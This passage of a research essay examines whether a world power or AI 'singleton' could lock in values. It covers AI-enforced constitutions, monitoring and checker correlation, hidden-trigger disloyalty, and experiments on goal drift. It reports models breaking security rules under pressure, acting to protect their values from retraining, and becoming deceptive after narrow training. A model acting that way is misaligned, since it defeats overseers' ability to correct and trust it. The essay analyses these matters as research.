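The same panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts it at 10 per cent if AI progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. These figures aren't estimates of the chance of a singleton either, because an AI or a government might take control without killing anyone, and a war on that scale could leave power more divided than before.

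The summit survey's question has the advantage of including the word "permanent". But it counts extinction from any cause, and several AI systems could take power from humanity without any one of them ruling the others. Respondents also understood the question differently. One did not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. Another considered permanent disempowerment much more likely than extinction, but thought the resulting future might still be good. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 per cent.

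Of these 59 respondents, 43 also wanted more or much more work on the danger of people using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. The average answer was +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more). These answers don't show how likely respondents thought such a takeover was, since people can want more work on an unlikely danger because few others are working on it.

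The organisers invited leading figures in work on existential risk, a field that attracts people who already think the danger is high. One critic complained that they had favoured a particular circle within that field and had given attendees essays arguing for more attention to human takeovers. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays. Even if they did, the respondents were a concerned group, and we can't infer from their answers what AI researchers in general think.

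The median attendee gave AGI, defined as the ability to automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, an even chance of arriving by 2033. If a singleton formed at about that time, a movement whose influence faded by 1 per cent a year would keep over nine-tenths of its present influence. On this point the singleton reply looks much stronger than it did under the historical projections, which put a world state centuries away. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on its risks, and so to attend such a summit. AGI could also arrive long before a singleton, or without one.

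The foreign policy experts were nearly evenly split over whether the most advanced AI would spread, with 46 per cent expecting it to be concentrated among "a few actors". Brandt and Segal suggest that one group expects progress to keep requiring more computing power, which only a few can afford, while the other expects new methods to make leading models small and cheap. The 46 per cent is a share of experts, not the probability they assign to concentration, and "a few actors" could mean three rival companies and two rival states. The experts' views on governance bear more directly on the treaty route. More than 80 per cent expect AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. They consider an agreement between the United States and China the most likely way to reach binding rules, a prospect that Brandt and Segal call dim. Three-quarters expect companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage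 over states. These are forecasts for the next decade from specialists in world politics, most of whom may have thought little about superintelligence.

Clarke and colleagues come closest to addressing a single world power because they asked about one AI controlling the whole world. They sent their survey to 135 researchers and received 75 replies. The middle half of the answers for this scenario ranged from 5 to 20 per cent, and respondents gave their own confidence a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69 per cent had lowered their estimate, perhaps because other scenarios now seemed more likely to happen first.

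The figure is conditional on an AI catastrophe, so it has to be multiplied by the chance of one. Someone who put that chance at 25 per cent would get about 3 per cent. This covers only a hostile AI that rises quickly, and leaves out dictators, dominant states, world governments formed by treaty, and an AI that took over and then ruled well. The total for all singletons could be several times higher. These surveys neither confirm nor rule out the 20 per cent in the worked example. A better survey would ask separately whether one agency will be able to overrule every government by a given date, and whether it will still have that power a century later.

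### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill offers a forecast of a different kind in his essay on path-dependence for Forethought. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance is a measure of uncertainty, the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean. If V is the value of the future and C stands for everything that happens this century, then

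Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C])

The left side is today's uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty we should expect to remain in 2100, and the last term is the part this century's events will settle. On MacAskill's estimate, the last term is about a third of the total.

This is compatible with a one-in-three chance of lock-in, but does not imply one. Suppose the future will be worth either 100 or 0, with even odds, so the variance is 2,500. If there is a one-in-three chance that events this century completely settle the outcome, and the odds otherwise stay even, the expected variance falls by a third, to about 1,670. It falls by the same amount if events this century are certain to shift the odds to 79 to 21, either for or against the good outcome, without settling it. In that case, the outcome would still be quite uncertain in 2100.

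The essay gives no calculation for the figure, so the figure is best read as one informed person's judgement. It also comes from an advocate of work to improve the long-term future, and that work would matter less if nothing could be settled soon. Much of the reasoning depends on AGI arriving in time. MacAskill cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100.

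He is more direct about world power, calling it "reasonably likely" that a global hegemon will arise in the decades after AGI, though he gives no number. He expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others because even a small lead could soon become decisive. Bostrom believes a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but he sets no deadline, so the two forecasts are hard to compare.

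MacAskill attributes most of the expected fall in variance to causes other than human extinction or a loss of control to AI. These could include a dictator or dominant alliance, but also a lasting division of space among many groups, or many people choosing to fix their own beliefs permanently. Someone could therefore accept his estimate of a third and still think a singleton is unlikely.

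## Whether a singleton could hold its values fixed

Even if one power came to dominate the world within decades, it could later lose the values that early efforts had given it. The worked example assumes that influence inside a singleton fades at a rate of one in a million a year. Large polities in Taagepera's data declined about five thousand times as fast. The fullest case that AI could close this gap is an engineering argument in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023).

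### The engineering argument

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that once AGI exists, people could build an institution that pursues almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Its builders would have to preserve a detailed record of the values, staff the institution with AI systems that faithfully carry them out, and prevent disruption from inside or outside. The argument assumes that AGI costs no more than human labour, but not that it is superintelligent. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that suitable AI systems might take more time to develop after AGI arrives.

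Written laws make a poor record of values because they cover only the situations their drafters thought of. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent years discussing hard cases with the institution's founders. If campaigners won a law protecting digital minds, a stored mind that understood the law's purpose could apply it to kinds of mind that nobody had imagined when it passed.

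Digital storage also makes copying errors very rare. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular bit wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote gets it wrong about three times in a trillion. Protecting against larger accidents, such as fires and earthquakes, requires copies in different places. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates how many are needed. If accidents destroy each copy with probability μ per year, and someone promptly replaces any lost copy, the chance of losing all N copies in the same year is μ^N. With μ at 1 per cent and five copies, that is one in ten billion per year, or about 0.01 per cent over a million years.

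With a fixed number of copies, the record will still eventually be lost, because even a tiny constant risk adds up. But the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. In this example, the institution could add a sixth copy after a million years, a seventh after ten million and so on, and its chance of ever losing the record would stay at about 0.01 per cent. Preserving the record therefore takes few copies, as long as no single event can destroy or corrupt them all. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common-mode risks to matter far more in practice than independent accidents.

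Getting AI systems to carry out the values is harder, since nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than today's developers do. It could use AI of roughly human ability, and could accept slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban competing systems. The AI's values would also not have to match the founders' exactly, because a single handover to a system that mostly shared them might lose less than hundreds of handovers from one human generation to the next. If the problem remains unsolved when AGI spreads, they expect misaligned AI to rule the world, but leave open whether that world would be stable.

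Finnveden and his co-authors address disruption by assuming that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. Foreign invasion is then impossible, and loyal machines make a coup much harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise treats the permanent loyalty of AI supporters as easier to secure than that of human ones. Ending ageing would not be enough by itself to prevent disruption. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people did not age.

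Natural disasters look manageable too. One estimate puts the risk that they end human civilisation this century at about one in 10,000, or one in a million a year. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants, and AI systems running on nuclear power could keep running without plants. AI guards would also outnumber human opponents. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour in 2022, so a rich institution could eventually afford to assign one AI guard to every person. The institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into unclaimed space. Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt is about cybersecurity, because one attack could do worldwide damage if a single system ran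 the world.

### Time spans, confidence and limits of the claim

Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid and the argument about faithful AI less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last a few million years on Earth, because an institution could survive that long even if it stopped all growth and invention. Lasting a trillion years would require space travel, because the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. A society that lasted that long might also encounter aliens. Setting aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

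These figures concern only what people could build, which is a much weaker claim than that they will build it. The essay allows that almost nobody might create an institution whose goals they could not later change, and that most people might reach similar values after enough thought. Its argument also does not require extraordinary effort to achieve stability, which might arise almost by default if ageing ended, inventors ran out of major inventions, and AI could serve any goal equally well.

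The worked example needs an estimate of what a singleton would actually do. An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years fails at an average rate of about 0.7 in a million per year, so the example's rate fits a singleton that seriously tries to fix its values and has the working engineering to do it. Someone who thinks only a tenth of singletons would manage this should apply the low rate to that tenth and a higher rate to the rest. After a million years, the singleton's contribution would be about a tenth of the original figure.

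### An AI-enforced constitution

In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could apply these ideas to a written constitution:

1. Train an AI system to understand the text and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the system the power to enforce it. The system might run the country, or all military and police AI might obey the constitution and consult the system about unclear cases.
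3. Store copies of the system in several places.
4. Reload the original to check that the systems now enforcing the constitution still hold to it after everything they have learned.

In the last and most unusual step, the institution can load the original system and ask whether a later decision fits the text. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever judges disagree about the American constitution. If the text bans the creation of digital minds that suffer, and the enforcement system in use 500 years later approves engineers' design for a new kind of digital worker, the institution can ask the original system whether that approval fits the ban.

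The original knows nothing about the intervening 500 years, so someone must brief it, and whoever writes the briefing may sway the verdict. Finnveden and colleagues propose loading many copies and giving each the evidence in a different order. The copies could also debate what a fair briefing would contain. If they still disagree, the institution can choose a safe option, which here would be to reject the design. A less informed copy could also question the current enforcement system and reject that system's ruling if even an accurate summary showed a breach of the original rules.

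For ordinary tasks, the institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. Systems that needed long experience would work under supervisors who knew less about the task but could stop a catastrophic action. Testing could miss a disloyal system that waits for a signal no tester can produce. For example, it could misbehave only when shown the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to verify but extremely hard to find. To address this, the institution could supervise systems closely whenever such an input appears and inspect their internal computations for hidden plans. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make sacrifices for transparency could eventually achieve a high degree of it.

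### Extending control step by step

A new ruler would not need any of this to work perfectly at the start. A government could use ten secure years to obtain twenty more, and then forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

If the first period lasts ten years and each later period lasts twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover more than a million years. A government with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period would have a 42 per cent chance of surviving all 17. If its chance of failure started at 10 per cent and halved each period, it would have an 81 per cent chance of surviving forever. Both cases assume that control improves enough for the yearly risk to fall at least as fast as the periods lengthen. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.5 per cent, the government would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving the first period but almost no chance of surviving the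 tenth, which lasts 5,120 years.

MacAskill argues that rulers would have reasons to take the early steps even if they had no plans for the distant future. Rapid technological change could bring easily made biological weapons and highly persuasive new ideologies, so rulers might build surveillance systems for immediate safety. Longer lifespans would give them a selfish reason to keep their power. Once the systems exist, keeping control for another decade takes little effort, and giving it up might look reckless to anyone who fears that fascists will take over next. Finnveden and colleagues add that a group unsure of its values could stabilise other parts of society first and settle the values over centuries.

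This supports the second step of the singleton reply but may weaken the third. If a government secured its own position for 300 years before it fixed any values, a movement's influence would keep fading. At a loss of 1 per cent a year, only 5 per cent of that influence would remain. Early entrenchment helps the movement only if rulers protect its concern for suffering as well as their own positions.

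### Scattered goals and easy editing

Tomasik doubts that future AI will have goals in a form anyone can protect. A single agent with one precisely specified goal could copy that goal to its successors. But AGI might instead resemble a society of many parts that pull in different directions, as human brains and economies do. Such a system's values would change as its parts grew stronger or weaker. Hanson likewise says that many different parts of a large, complex system help determine what it does in any situation.

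The best answer to this is to store the whole mind rather than a list of its goals, because an institution that can restore the complete system does not have to find the values inside it. This works for a guardian of limited size, but not for a world government whose aims emerge from billions of citizens, since nobody could restore a whole society to an earlier state. A singleton of that kind could keep its values only by giving a protected guardian authority over the rest of society.

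Hanson accepts that someone might build AI systems whose values are small, separately stored and insulated from everything else they learn. He expects even these values to drift, because systems with other values would compete with them and gain influence. A singleton could prevent such competition from outside, but its own departments and regional governments might still compete for resources, and the ones that interpreted the constitution most conveniently could grow fastest. Central control over budgets and copying would limit this competition but would also make the centre a more attractive target.

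Tomasik also points out that software is easy to edit. Human brains change slowly, which may explain why some values appear in nearly every culture, whereas someone could rewrite an AI system's goals overnight. He therefore expects AGI to speed up value drift unless people work hard to prevent it. An institution could also undo a bad change overnight, so the outcome depends on who controls the updates. A faction that captured the update system for one day might change every copy on Earth, and backups would help only if some were beyond its reach. Sandberg and Armstrong warn about this kind of common-mode risk.

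### Drift in agents that want to keep their goals

An agent usually has a reason to protect its goals. Tomasik quotes an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which an arsonist rewrites a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would try very hard to prevent this, because its future self would destroy what it now loves. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this claim for agents that plan perfectly and judge future changes by their current goals.

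Real agents make mistakes, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the kind of mistake matters. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world loses some value, but the loss does not grow over time. An agent that sometimes chooses slightly worse actions than it could may do far worse. Its possible loss after t steps is

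loss = min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

where ε is the largest mistake it makes at any one time, γ is the weight it gives to the next step compared with the present one, and 1/(1 − γ) is all the value it could obtain. Suppose γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, so that a mistake costs at most a ten-thousandth of the total. The possible loss is 0.03 per cent of the total after 100 steps, 1.5 per cent after 500 and everything after about 920.

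The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A change to its goals that will do great harm in 900 steps looks almost harmless today, so a small lapse in judgement is enough for the agent to accept it. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that such agents would usually decay so badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody outside can correct it. Neither assumption would hold if a singleton had one set of systems propose changes and another approve them. An agent that barely discounted the future would also have much more time, since with γ at 0.999 the same mistakes would take about 11,500 steps to put everything at risk.

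### A billion small chances of error

Small risks can add up over many changes. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI needs to prove that its changes to itself are correct. Otherwise, he says, each change carries an independent chance of failure, and the AI would be almost certain to fail over a billion changes.

If each change has a one-in-a-billion chance of error, the chance of making a billion changes without an error is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power of a billion, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 63 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the institution would have to lower the chance of error to about one in a hundred billion per change. The worked example's rate of one in a million per year already requires extraordinary reliability, because at a thousand changes a year it means a one-in-a-billion chance of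 error per change.

Tomasik doubts that proofs can guarantee that a singleton's values stay fixed. Present AI learns its behaviour from data, and engineers often cannot interpret the result, let alone prove theorems about it. A system that can learn without limit may also be harder to prove things about. Checking a more intelligent successor is harder still. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem has already appeared on a small scale in self-modifying AI, where successors inherited an instruction to skip a security check even after further development on clean tasks.

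However, the 63 per cent figure assumes that errors are independent, permanent and passed on to every later version. If most errors have a common cause, the figure changes. Suppose the guardian's design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw that causes an error in one change out of a million, and that without the flaw the guardian never errs. The average error rate is still one in a billion per change, but the chance of any error in a billion changes is only about 0.1 per cent. If the flaw exists, the guardian will make about a thousand errors. The institution's prospects then depend mainly on whether it got the design right at the start.

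Correction helps even more directly. If checkers catch and reverse 99 per cent of errors, the effective rate falls from one in a billion to the required one in a hundred billion. Resetting a system to the original also keeps errors from accumulating. If a copy is reset after one day, any error in it disappears, unless the copy has altered the original or done something irreversible. A billion days of such work is more like a billion separate short jobs than a billion changes to one mind.

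The institution could also make fewer changes, or make later ones much safer. If the chance of failure were 1 per cent for the first major redesign and fell tenfold with each one after that, the total chance of failure would never exceed about 1.1 per cent. But the checks must be sound, because a flaw in the part of a system that recognises flaws may never be found and may let others through.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

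Votes and supervisors correct errors well only if they fail on different occasions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In a test of 15 open-weight AI models, the correlation between pairs of models' answers was about 0.25. The table applies the formula to the billion changes above, assuming each checker misses a tenth of the errors.

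| Checks on each change | Chance of at least one lasting error |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| One checker | 9.5% |
| Two checkers with independent mistakes | 1.0% |
| Two checkers with a correlation of 0.25 | 3.2% |
| Two checkers with a correlation of 0.8 | 7.9% |

Correlation between checkers' misses reduces the benefit of a second checker more when the checkers are very good. If each misses one error in a million, two independent checkers would both miss one in a trillion. If their misses had a correlation of 0.25, they would both miss one in four million, so adding the second checker would only cut the institution's missed errors to a quarter.

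Present AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Copies of a single founding guardian would be more alike than any of these models.

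A singleton could build its guardians to different designs. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one method of reading their internal states, but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. Making the checkers more accurate helped more than making them more varied. These results come from testing current models on factual claims, and an institution with centuries to work might achieve much greater accuracy and variety.

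Nobody will have an answer key for what the founders would have wanted in an unforeseen case. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, which is to check for contradictions. If a checker accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", it must be wrong about one of them, and a supervisor can see this without doing the arithmetic. A supervisor could give guardians similar pairs of claims about the constitution. But two guardians that both accept the false claim and reject the true one would pass just as two correct guardians would, so the test would miss consistent misreadings of the founders' values.

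Keeping a human in charge of large decisions would add a different kind of check. Tomasik doubts that this would help much, since voters already struggle to judge policies, and humans could hardly follow a galaxy-wide network of fast computers that understood far more than they did. A human might still recognise a gross betrayal of the founding values, but would find subtle drift much harder to detect.

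### Arguments that fool the guardian

A guardian could also go wrong even if its stored values never changed. Suppose the constitution forbids suffering in digital minds, and an engineering system presents an argument that a cheaper kind of worker cannot suffer. The argument is mistaken, but the guardian accepts it because of a flaw in how it reasons about consciousness. It approves billions of the new workers, believing that it has followed the rule. Reloading the original guardian doesn't help, because the original has the same flaw and would accept the same argument.

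Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could refuse to consider arguments that might cause it. If some argument regularly made newly loaded guardians change their minds or disagree, the institution could train simple AI systems to recognise it and keep it away from the rest. At the extreme, it could forbid all philosophy that might change its values and all technology that raised unfamiliar moral questions.

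To use such a filter, the institution would have to recognise misleading arguments without being misled by them. Banning philosophy while allowing invention may not work either, since whether a new kind of digital worker can suffer is partly a philosophical question. The institution could permit only the kinds of mind that its founders had already approved. That would block the false argument in this example, but it would also block a sound argument that one of the approved kinds suffers. Giving up new technology might also sacrifice enormous value. An institution can probably protect itself against bad arguments, but the more complete the protection, the less it can correct its founders' mistakes.

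### Control across space

Distance is another problem, because a central government cannot check on colonies that its messages take centuries to reach. The philosopher Phil Torres argues that settlers would develop into separate species with their own cultures and fight one another endlessly. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, objects that this argument treats very different distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which is comparable to the delays in ancient empires. The reply predicts some of the effects Torres describes only across the whole galaxy, where messages would take millennia, or between galaxies, where they would take millions of years.

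Local governors in ancient empires often broke away, and distant colonies might do the same. Finnveden and colleagues would avoid this problem by sending copies of the guardian with the settlers, so that no colony would need instructions from home. If two colonies met after a long separation and had developed different methods, both would follow a procedure the founders had fixed in advance for settling disputes. An institution that only needed to outlive the sun could also stay within a few neighbouring star systems, where messages take a few years.

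Suppose 10,000 isolated colonies each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing the founding values. At first, an average of one colony will lose them every century, and after a million years about 37 per cent will still have them. A single world with the same failure rate would have about a 37 per cent chance of keeping the values over that period, and would otherwise lose them entirely. The expected influence is the same, but spreading out makes a total loss very unlikely and a partial loss nearly certain.

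The calculation treats colonies whose values have drifted as no more successful than the others. Hanson instead pictures space settlement with much variation between colonies and selection among them. If colonies that abandoned the founding values spread faster, they could take most of the unclaimed territory, and a drift rate of one in a million would greatly understate the loss. The singleton could reduce this danger by settling all the territory within reach before drift occurred, particularly if colonies were easy to defend. But easily defended colonies would also be hard to recapture if they drifted.

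Aliens are the outside threat that would remain even if a singleton dominated humanity. Finnveden and his co-authors cite models in which humanity probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, so aliens matter little for the next few million years. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space should leave only a few dozen neighbouring galaxies within reach. An institution that controlled those galaxies by then would never meet outsiders again.

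### Fixed values or open reflection

A ruler able to fix its values might not choose to. The simplest motive, which any ruler would have, is to prevent a future ruler with different values from destroying what it wants. Another could be to reassure rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it the power to do so. They point out that promises are hard to believe because officials may be replaced, or may want different things once they are dominant. One option they discuss is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide AI systems. A leading power might therefore fix some of its values early to avoid an attack. Such a promise could be temporary, since rivals might need reassurance only until they caught up.

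Other rulers might fix a procedure instead of an outcome because they are unsure of their values and afraid of making a permanent mistake. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few that their founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The AI systems in such an institution would have to accept new instructions without resistance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) studies goals that give an AI system no reason to prevent updates that arrive through a designated channel. If the goals are also "recursively corrigible", any AI systems it builds to pursue them will accept updates in the same way. Whoever controls the channel can then change everything, so the institution protects the procedure for revising its values rather than the values themselves.

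Openness of this kind would weaken the singleton reply in some cases. If careful reflection leads institutions to the same values whatever values they start with, an early movement could affect only how soon a reflective singleton came to care about suffering. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that their claim about preserving many different values would then hold only for institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions, and they hope such institutions would be rare. If institutions that start with different values still differ after reflection, early influence could survive, though perhaps in a form the movement would not have predicted.

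A dictator might keep his original values because nobody made him question them. MacAskill thinks moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people must answer those who disagree. A world ruler could avoid hearing opposing views, and might design a population that agreed with him. His values could then last as long as he did, even if he never formally decided to fix them.

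## Experiments on how firmly AI systems keep their values

The engineering argument relies on AI guardians that keep their values while they handle new cases, learn and hand over to successors. Nobody has built such a guardian, but researchers have tested how easily current AI systems depart from their initial goals and values. Most of the tests use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers can give a model a goal for one task through written instructions, or more lasting tendencies through training, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds.

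### Goals set by instruction

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news articles and emails arguing for the opposite goal, but no direct order to switch. If a model put 80 per cent of its budget into shares that fit its assigned goal without this pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score was 0.2.

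When the instructions only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Adding a few sentences that called profit the model's "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift. In a harder test, each model had to pursue the other goal temporarily as a means to its own goal, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the other goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell shares it should no longer have held.

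The models seem to have drifted because they copied their own earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated word fragment, drift was much lower, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the models' past replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. If the pattern holds more widely, a guardian told to put security first until a crisis had passed might keep doing so afterwards out of habit.

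Newer models do better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when these models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Some identified the right goal but still didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift. A similar test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

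This is a problem for plans to reset guardians to their original state, because a reset guardian would still have to read its predecessors' records, which could draw it into their mistakes. Menon and colleagues also found the opposite failure when they rewrote the instructions halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An institution that revised its values through an approved procedure would not want guardians that kept following the old ones.

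Instructions can also conflict with values a model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models programming tasks with a rule to follow, and added code comments with arguments against the rule. When told to save time by skipping a security check, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth of twelve tasks. It rarely broke the reverse rule, which put security first. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, gave up privacy under pressure, so training does not protect the same values in every model. The study used small programs and somewhat artificial rules, with ten runs per condition. Still, it suggests that a constitution's text may influence its AI guardian less than the values the guardian learned in training.

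In longer tasks, sudden breakdowns may matter more than gradual drift. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) per run. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it had a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a single guardian, left running, would stay reliable.

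### Do models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offer some evidence against Tomasik's view that AI may lack goals definite enough to protect. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They then looked for a single scale of value that would explain the choices. On this scale, each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

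P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth one unit more than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The scale predicted larger models' choices better. Larger models were also less likely to contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest did so in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, and its scales correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices not used to build them.

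However, the same paper reports a gap between these preferences and what the models do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work that found only moderate coherence when researchers looked at models' behaviour instead of their stated preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should pay $10 to swap the second for the first, but no single scale of value fitted the models' answers. A guardian would face a similar task whenever it had to judge what its founders would have wanted.

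Mazeika and colleagues also asked about outcomes in which a model's own preferences would later be reversed. The larger the model, the more it disliked reversals of its strongest preferences. Arike and colleagues note that some models have even acted to protect their values from retraining. But a model that dislikes a change may not be able to prevent it. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73 to 91 per cent.

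Larger models' preferences also resembled each other more, perhaps because developers train them on largely the same text. If so, a movement that changes what many people write might influence the leading models, whichever company builds them. Nobody has tested this, and later training could override any such influence.

### Values under further training

Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally on judgements about which answers are better. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how the last two stages changed four small models' answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change came early in the training on example answers. One model's probability of taking a neutral position on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and was close to its peak within the first 9 per cent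 of that stage.

In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, the last stage of training, which used standard pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed the model's positions little. This is weak evidence that early values last, because the two kinds of answers expressed nearly the same values, so the training barely favored some values over others. When the researchers used pairs with contrasting values, the last stage could change the model's positions.

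In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested persistence more directly. They produced eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose answers to survey questions ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then tried to make each version balanced.

- A second round of example answers, with a roughly even mix of opinions, balanced every version.
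- Training on pairs of better and worse answers left the versions close to where they started if the mix was even. Extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing opinions.
- Some sequences that included reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own answers over others, could not restore balance with any mix.

The last result may arise because reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Repetition also made opinions harder to change. One attempt to override the models' opinions without further training changed 2 per cent of answers in models that leaned Republican throughout two stages of training, and 10 per cent in models that began neutral and became Republican.

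Values can also pass to other models by accident. When Liu and colleagues trained new models on the outputs of opinionated ones, the new models picked up the same preferences, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. This could help a singleton pass its values to new guardians, but it could also spread values nobody chose. The evidence comes from small models and survey answers, and may not apply to a powerful system's deepest aims.

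### Narrow training with broad effects

Learning a specialised skill can change a model's general character. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and deceived people in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that models did not change in this way if they learned secure code, or insecure code presented as teaching material.

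Emergent misalignment is less general than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data and found no clear link with size, so it remains uncertain whether larger models are more vulnerable.

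Good starting values gave little protection. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, models that initially behaved better deteriorated more, though this may partly reflect a general sensitivity to training. The new values don't seem especially firm either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples reversed the damage almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. When the lengths were similar, training could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

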